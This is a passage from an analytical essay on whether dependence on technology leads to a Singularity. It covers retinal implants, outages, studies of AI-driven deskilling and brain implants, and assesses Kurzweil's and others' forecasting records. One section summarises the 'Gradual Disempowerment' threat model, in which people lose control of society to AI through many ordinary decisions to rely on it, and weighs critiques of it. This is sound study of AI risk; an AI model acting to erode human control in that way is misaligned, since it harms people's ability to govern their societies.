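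The phone example shows dependence, because a country that skipped landlines has no older network to fall back on, but neither example shows a trend towards merger. People replace their phones every few years, switch makers when they like and put the phone down to sleep. Jensen also quotes the remark that people "transform, and even subvert, the intentions of designers". This reshaping of technology by its users fits Garreau's Prevail scenario better than a Singularity beyond their control.

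Jensen's only evidence of merger is the artificial retina. In one test, a patient named Barbara Campbell, blinded by an inherited disease, correctly identified a row of letters. Jensen thought this demonstrated "the potential for human enhancement". From these three examples he concluded that technological advances and a "historically adaptive society" would create the conditions for the Singularity by 2035.

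### What happened to the artificial retina

Campbell's implant was the Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor worn on the belt, which reduced it to 60 black-and-white pixels and sent them to electrodes on the retina. Campbell used it on busy pavements and on the subway, and found it helped more the longer she used it. In 2013, after four years, she was changing trains when she heard a few beeps and the system shut down permanently. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* investigation that StatNano (2022) reposted, she decided against a second operation and still has the dead implant in her left eye.

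Her device failed while its maker was still in business and trying to repair it, but other patients lost the company's support. In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to tell them that it was phasing out the implant but would keep a full support team. In March 2020 it laid off most of its staff without telling the patients. More than 350 people had received the implant by then. One of them, Ross Doerr, later needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but his doctors couldn't get safety information about the implant because nobody at the company answered. Doerr said in an interview accompanying Strickland and Harris (2022), *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, that he had learned that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

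Another patient, Jeroen Perk, dropped his processor and broke it. He got his sight back only because another patient and a doctor had spare parts. StatNano (2023) reposted a follow-up that describes others who pieced together working systems from leftover components. Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the affair to "bricking", when a smart device stops working because its maker no longer supports it.

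Campbell and Doerr don't fully meet the definition of dependence, because neither had lost a skill or an alternative by accepting the implant. But both ended up worse off in one respect than if they had refused it, because a device that no longer works can cause medical problems and interfere with scans if it stays in the eye. Merger also makes it harder to leave a supplier. Customers of a failed phone maker can buy another phone, but Second Sight's customers needed eye surgery to remove a product that nobody could replace.

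The company's finances also count against the idea that human merger with technology spreads by itself. Second Sight charged about $150,000 for each device in the United States and still lost money. Even if all 350 had sold at that price, they would have brought in about $52 million, less than the company raised in a single share offering in 2021. In 2022 it merged with a drug-delivery firm to form Vivani Medical, and a subsidiary called Cortigent took over its work on a visual implant for the brain, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Kurzweil's feedback, in which success attracts money that pays for the next improvement, did not occur. Patients never received the software upgrades they had expected to sharpen their vision.

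### When shared systems fail

Ordinary dependence also extends to suppliers, often ones that people have never heard of. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

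Those machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. Their failure did so much damage because airlines, banks and hospitals tend to pay for strong security software, so one supplier's mistake disrupted many essential services at once. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand, which shows that they used computers for that job but could manage without them. However, no one could reschedule thousands of crews by hand.

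In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity for much of a day. Trains stopped, and many card payments and phone networks failed. Much of the seemingly new dependence on phones and digital payments is therefore further dependence on the electrical grid, which is more than a century old.

Neither failure involved an attacker, though Jensen worries that a hostile individual could cause one deliberately. In both cases, most services returned within hours or days. Short outages show that societies depend on networks, but not how they would cope with a loss lasting months.

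### Do people lose skills to AI?

AI could create a different kind of dependence by taking over work that people need to practise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews data from more than four million conversations with Anthropic's assistant. Skilled professionals account for much of this use. People worked with the AI in about 57% of the conversations and handed it the task in 43%. About one conversation in eight was for coursework. In nearly half of a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, students gave an instruction and took the answer with little further engagement.

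These records show very large-scale use, but Fan points out that they can't show whether anyone is losing a skill or failing to gain one. To find that out, researchers have to take the AI away and compare its former users with people who never had it, which is also what the definition of dependence requires.

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence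 in Colonoscopy*, describes the study's design and weaknesses.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to the two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that it didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. That makes the result harder to dismiss. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

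*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills this way. But two other studies tested for the effect and didn't find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% afterwards, which was not reliably different from their starting rate.

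The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations at a single centre. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that performance without AI didn't decline and that doctors already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial also warns that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The Polish and Norwegian results differ, but a modest loss of skill would fit both. Allowing for chance, the Polish fall could have been as small as 1.6 percentage points, while the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of up to about five points among experienced doctors. The Norwegian experts also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

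Even if the Polish result is correct, the AI can still benefit patients overall. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of eight points. Suppose doctors gain eight points whenever they have the AI and lose six whenever they don't. Patients would then be worse off overall only if the AI was missing from more than 57% of examinations. Depending on a technology can be sensible if its supply is reliable, which is why people accept depending on electricity.

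### Experiments on learning and memory

The warnings from experiments with students and other learners are more consistent. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people a series of fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Anthropic ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who used an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI and then took a quiz on it. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later.

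| Experiment | Measure, without AI | Earlier AI users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first version | Fraction problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, improved version | Fraction problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| Anthropic | Quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Barcaui | Test score after 45 days | 57.5% | 68.5% |

The first version of the fractions experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved too few problems in the first stage, but weak participants could pass that stage by copying the chatbot. In the improved version, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. Participants also earned a flat fee of a few dollars regardless of their answers, so some of the gap may reflect reluctance to try rather than inability. In Barcaui's study, the published statistics imply that only about 85 of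 the 120 students took the test, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the improved fractions experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who asked for hints. In Anthropic's trial, engineers who asked the AI to explain things scored 65% or more on average, while those who let it do the work scored below 40%. People chose their own approach in both studies, so keener learners may simply have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied how much it cost to request help in a logic-puzzle experiment. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it.

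A trial that Fan describes comes closer to settling the point because it randomized the tool's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned about a thousand high-school students to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that offered only hints, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-only chatbot did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

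Some experiments find no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that, after losing the AI, less educated participants did slightly better than similarly educated people who had never had it, and more educated participants did no worse. Fan also cites a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later work done without it. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction, since the experiments are small and the large datasets don't measure skill.

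Dependence on technology is much harder to reverse when beginners never learn a skill than when experts get rusty. Experts can practise again, and the profession still has people who can teach, but if beginners never learn, the profession eventually runs out of teachers. In Anthropic's trial, the largest gap was in finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI system's work.

### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

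Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and link the neocortex, its outer layer, to computers in the cloud. Nobody has built such robots. Existing devices use electrodes that surgeons place in or near the brain, mostly for people with paralysis.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. A robot inserts fine threads carrying about a thousand electrodes into the part of the brain that plans movement, and the user moves a cursor by intending to move a hand. Some of the first patient's threads slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers had to adjust the software to restore his control. Neuralink's rival Synchron avoids open brain surgery by inserting electrodes through a vein, and had implanted its device in ten people by 2025. Users of these systems can browse the web, send messages and play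 games.

Other implants decode speech. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco turned the attempted speech of two paralysed women into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis reached about 97% accuracy with a man who had motor neurone disease, at about 32 words a minute. These are large gains for people who can barely speak. But ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly through one of these implants than by talking.

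By January 2026 Neuralink counted 21 participants in its trials. Growth from one person to 21 in two years is a doubling every five and a half months. If that continued, nearly 80 million people, or about 1% of humanity, would have the implant by the end of 2035. But exponential and logistic growth look alike this early, and the number of users has an obvious limit because the present device is for people with severe paralysis. To expand beyond that group, companies would need an implant that healthy people wanted, and regulators would need evidence that its benefits justified opening healthy people's skulls.

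Cochlear implants show how high that barrier is. They send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve, and roughly a million people have received one over several decades. Surgery often destroys any hearing left in the ear, so many recipients depend on the device as well as being physically joined to it. Jensen expected "cochlear, oral and optical implants" to replace mobile phones. Cochlear implants already work, but people with normal hearing still buy earphones, which provide most of the benefit and can be taken out.

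### Does dependence lead to a Singularity?

Electricity is the best test of whether dependence on a technology leads to merger with it. Rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century, more deeply with every decade, yet the grid remains outside the body. People accept implants when nothing outside the body can do the job, as with a failing heart or a paralysed hand, and how much they depend on a technology has little to do with that decision. Better external devices may delay merger, because each improvement leaves less for an implant to add.

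A Singularity doesn't require merger either, since Good's ultraintelligent machine would need no implants. Only Kurzweil and, later, Jensen define the Singularity as including merger.

Dependence could still affect the pace of change. People who can't do without a service will keep paying for faster and more reliable versions, and that money funds research. Dependence also makes technology harder to stop, because a government can ban a product that few people use far more easily than one its hospitals rely on.

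But dependence also makes people cautious. Many banks still run their core accounts on software written decades ago in COBOL because they can't risk breaking it. After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. Regulators test medicines and aircraft slowly for the same reason. Jensen overlooks that people are often least willing to make quick changes to the technologies they need most.

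Expert opinion on the next decade is uneasy but not apocalyptic. *Being Human in 2035* (2025), by Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie of Elon University, asked about 300 technology experts how AI would change people by that year. Of these, 61% expected the change to be at least deep and meaningful. Half expected roughly equal benefit and harm, 23% expected mostly harm and 16% mostly benefit. On nine of twelve human traits, including the willingness to think deeply and confidence in one's own abilities, more of them expected decline than improvement. The experts were not a random sample, and an expectation of deep change gives little support to a Singularity forecast. However, their worries about thinking and confidence match the results of the less favourable learning experiments.

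### Losing control without a sudden event

The most serious argument about dependence comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through a long series of ordinary decisions to rely on AI. This could happen without humans merging with technology, a sudden leap in AI's abilities, or a hostile machine.

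"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over that work, people lose the power that came from being needed. A state that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to its voters. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence the rules, so a loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that keeps people in charge when its rivals don't may go out of business, and a country that holds back from automating may fall behind its enemies.

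This is a better argument than Jensen's because it explains how dependence could become irreversible. By the time people noticed they had lost control, they might lack the skills to run things themselves and the bargaining power to demand a change. The argument is also consistent with the colonoscopy calculation, since every step toward dependence can leave the person who takes it better off.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. Yet a slow process gives the people it harms time to react. Workers who lose their jobs early on still have votes, unions and the ability to bring a city to a halt, and they could use these to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any country acting alone would lose ground to its competitors. That makes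 resistance harder, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit technologies that each had reason to want, as they did with biological weapons.

A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour does not always ignore them, either. Many oil-rich governments live on oil revenue and allow their people little say, but Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, helped by strong institutions that it already had. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has before it becomes rich. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because oil did not replace Norway's judges, teachers and civil servants, whereas AI might.

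AI could also increase ordinary people's influence, for example by giving them legal advice or helping them check officials' claims. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to strengthen human influence, so they don't regard its loss as inevitable.

The argument for a gradual loss of control is the hardest to assess because it does not specify an event or a date, and almost any new use of AI could count as a step towards that loss. However, its mechanism can be checked against economic data. If it is operating, wages should make up a shrinking share of national income, and taxes on wages should provide a smaller share of government revenue.

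## How such forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check premise 5, that technology will irreversibly transform human life by about 2045. But Kurzweil and others have published forecasts with specific dates since the 1980s, and enough of those dates have passed to show which kinds of forecast tend to come true.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described how people would live in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years. He added these to the correct ones to get a score of 86%.

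Other graders were much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, and a group from the volunteering website Youtopia rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong ran a similar exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu (2022) graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions for various dates and gave no credit for near misses.

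| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59 with various dates | 7% | 93% |

Graders can agree on the facts and still score a forecast differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be "disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading and he had not said that cables would be gone. A stricter grader would read the list of devices as a description of normal life in 2009 and mark the prediction false, because nearly every desktop display and many mice and keyboards still had cables.

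Partial credit can't explain most of the gap, however. By Kurzweil's own marks, 78% of his predictions were fully correct. Counting the essentially correct ones as well, and giving half a point for each partially correct one, raises his score to 92%. More of the gap comes from how loosely he reads his own words. As evidence that people commonly wore computers in their clothing, he cited phones in pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, and marked this partially correct while accepting that they did not.

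The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first half false and the second half true. The forecast is a miss if counted as one prediction but scores 50% if counted as two, even though the correct half predicted only that local roads would change little.

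None of the graders is ideal. Kurzweil has a commercial interest in his reputation as a forecaster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged $15,000 for nine-day executive courses. Armstrong's volunteers may not have known about every new product, and Luu notes that they gave only about three ratings per prediction about 2009. Luu's own list probably favours striking predictions, because people add those to Wikipedia. Even so, no independent count comes near 86%, and 30 to 40% is a fair estimate for the 2009 predictions.

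The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong's volunteers unanimously marked five of them false, all about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. Kurzweil also expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which did not arrive. He did much better on software. As he predicted, phones could transcribe speech and translate ordinary conversation by 2019. He was also right that neural networks would be in wide use, which few people in 1999 would have expected.

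### Economic growth and long life

Premise 5 is about human life as a whole, so Kurzweil's forecasts about income and longevity test it more directly than those about gadgets. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, reviews the economic forecasts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and 2021. He had said only that such growth was possible, but he also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", and seven years later the United States entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression. *The New Atlantis* reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* judged most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, including one of continued economic expansion.

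In his 2024 book, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed, but argued that official figures leave out the value of free digital services such as Facebook. He calculated that the roughly 186 million American adults on social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook, and that this time was worth $287 billion a year at the minimum wage. The arithmetic is right, but it ignores the value of what people did with that time before Facebook existed. The same method would value an hour of television at the same wage. The gain from Facebook is only the amount by which people prefer it to what they did before, which could be far smaller.

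Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have done worse still. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that on average people would stop getting closer to death. He based this on a claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu found that the true US figure was about 0.2 years. By 2016, 15 years after making the forecast, Kurzweil had delayed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

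### Two dates that have aged well

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In this test, judges converse by text with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. The bet has stricter rules, including two-hour interviews. Even a computer that passed under those rules might not match humans at every kind of work, since a machine can hold a convincing conversation without being able to run a laboratory.

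Most forecasters once thought 2029 was far too early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. By January 2026, according to FAI, the forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for "strong AGI" was 2033. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Several groups now give dates before 2029.

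Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but he meant minds that surpass people generally, and today's models still fall short of experts in some kinds of work. If such minds arrive by 2030, Vinge will have been right 37 years in advance. A 25-year window is much easier to hit than a single year, but few of his contemporaries would have accepted even a window that wide.

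If the two men's dates hold, that would not by itself show that they are good forecasters, because so many people have guessed when AI would reach the human level that some were bound to be close. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 such forecasts and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than amateurs. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

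Kurzweil at least had a method. He relied on growth in computing power, which turned out to be essential, but he also expected brain scans to supply the software, and they were not essential. If his 2029 forecast comes true, he will have been right partly for the reason he gave. That would still be weak evidence for his 2045 forecast, which depends on biology, medicine and the economy, where his record is poor.

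### The sceptics' record

A person who answered "no" to all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 would have been right about 65% of the time, much more often than Kurzweil, but would have missed machine translation and neural networks. Sceptics can score well without knowing much, because most specific predictions fail. A better test is how they did when something surprising was about to happen.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines two critics of AI, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. In the late 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus ridiculed this in 1965, noting that no program could yet play even amateur chess. A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, but he was right about Simon's deadline, since the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997. Kurzweil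 had forecast that defeat by 1998, one of his best predictions. Searle argued that a computer following rules would not understand what it was saying, however well it spoke. His argument is not a forecast, because no date or performance could prove it wrong.

Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan earned mostly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. This approach failed when he applied it to AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get As on most of his exams before 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

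Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on shorter-range questions, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

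Sceptics have done better on machines that have to work in the physical world. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, some running to 2050, and promised to grade them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of these reviews. Brooks was right to expect self-driving cars to spread more slowly than their makers promised. His list is a good model for other forecasters because he fixed the dates in advance, though some entries are hard to judge. For example, he expected no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and people might disagree about whether a given robot met that standard.

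Sceptics grade themselves generously too. In 2016 the biologist and AI specialist Ari Allyn-Feuer predicted that cars able to drive themselves without human help, even if only within set areas, would be neither on the market nor close to it by 2021. He counts that prediction as a success, yet Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. He may not have had one small service in mind, but Kurzweil could make the same defence of his prediction about wireless displays.

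### How ten steps made 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer also co-wrote one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts with Ted Sanders, then an engineer at OpenAI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was written for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45%. Under its definition, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must already be using it on a large scale. A superhuman AI scientist that was too expensive for ordinary jobs would not count.

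"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that all have to happen and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the ten estimates gives 0.4%.

| Step | Their estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Much closer, with gaps in long-term memory and learning on the job |
| AGI that learns faster than people | 40% | Good progress where a computer can check the answer, less in physical skills |
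| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | The price of a given performance is falling about 13-fold a year |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Promising demonstrations in factories |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open until 2043 |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open until 2043 |
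| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | Open until 2043 |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do when the steps share a cause. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true probability that all ten succeed is about 17%, because the steps tend to succeed together if AGI is easy. A forecaster who took the earlier successes into account would give 60% for the first step, 75% for the second and 84% for the third, since each success is evidence that AGI is easy to build.

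Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this objection. They wrote that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they adjusted some numbers in response, for example by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours. They probably didn't adjust enough. AI that could do most mental work would help to design cheaper chips, better robots and more efficient power stations, yet they gave the steps that would benefit most from this help probabilities of 16%, 60% and 46%.

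The probability they gave to running costs falling far enough now looks much too low. They estimated that AGI might need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, and that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve no more than 100-fold within 15 years. But much of the recent fall in AI prices comes from better software, which does the same work with fewer calculations, so the brain is a poorer guide than they assumed. The step isn't complete, though, because nobody can price a system that does nearly all human work until one exists.

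If a forecaster now gave the five technical steps 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 80% and left the other estimates unchanged, the result would be about 10%, or 26 times the original figure. Even if all five steps were certain, the five possible derailments would limit the total to 38%. The derailment estimates also depend on timing. A war or regulation that delays AI by five years would push it past 2043 if it was due in 2041, but not if it was due in 2031. Faster technical progress should therefore also raise the chance of avoiding derailment.

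### Military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead

Military planners have to look further ahead than most companies, because a major weapon can take two decades to develop. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested how accurate such forecasts are. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which Perconti directed. They used five sources from 1991 to 2000 that described land warfare in about 2020, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, such as a prediction that a robotic vehicle would act as a scout.

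Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields and could give partial credit. A technology counted as having arrived if any country had a tested prototype, a company was selling it, or an armed force was using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category was weapons that fire at targets in direct view, at 0.50.

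That is a far better record than Kurzweil's, and Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) repeated the finding for NATO. But the test was easier, because Kurzweil often predicted that people would commonly use a technology, whereas a military forecast could be scored as fully correct if a single working system existed anywhere. The researchers also left out statements that were too vague to judge, which would have improved Kurzweil's score as well. They were strict in one respect, since they treated "this may be possible by 2020" as "this will exist by 2020".

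The measured success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, that means between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A technology that arrived in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, because their 0.76 measures whether the technology exists by the deadline.

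Older forecasts were also more accurate about information technology than about other fields. Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright explains that computing already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. This supports Kurzweil's method for computers, but suggests he was wrong to apply it to medicine and the economy, which had no such trend.

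The biggest weakness of Kott and Perconti's study, as they acknowledge, is that it leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted. For a military planner, a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm. The retired general Robert Scales's Army After Next project supplied 14 of the study's statements. In *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, Scales (2018) writes that his team, looking ahead to 2025 from the mid-1990s, "completely missed" the world after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

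Even the correct predictions proved expensive. Scales believes his team identified the right technologies for a lighter, faster army but expected them to be ready too soon. The Army tried to build them into a programme called Future Combat Systems, which it cancelled after spending $18 billion. Most of the technologies matured about 12 years later. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 can therefore be correct and still lead planners to waste large sums on it in 2003.

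*Alternate Futures for 2025*, a 1996 paper from the Air Force's Air University, described several possible worlds instead of predicting one. They differed in how far Americans engaged with other countries, whether technology grew slowly or exponentially, and whether a few powers or many held influence. In "King Khan" an Asian giant overtakes the United States. In "Zaibatsu" multinational companies dominate. In "Digital Cacophony" rapid technological change gives individuals great power but leaves them isolated and anxious.

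The real 2025 partly resembled all three worlds, but none describes the year as a whole. China had become a rival to the United States, a few technology companies had enormous influence, and many people worried about how their phones were affecting them. It would be unfair to mark scenarios right or wrong, and just as unfair to count the matching parts as successful predictions. They were useful only if they led the Air Force to prepare for something it would otherwise have ignored.

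### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, one group's combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked about every occupation instead, gave even odds by 2116. The two events are almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Many experts evidently don't have a settled view, so a precise date from such a survey means little. The survey is also three years old and predates most of the progress in AI agents.

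The shortest forecasts come from small groups that follow AI closely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

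| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus, January 2026 | "Strong AGI" | 2033 |
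| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 |

Only the last row is a forecast of the Singularity. Kurzweil himself expects a 16-year gap between human-level AI and the Singularity, so someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 could still doubt that human life will be unrecognizable soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts expected less extreme effects. In 2025, its median member thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car.

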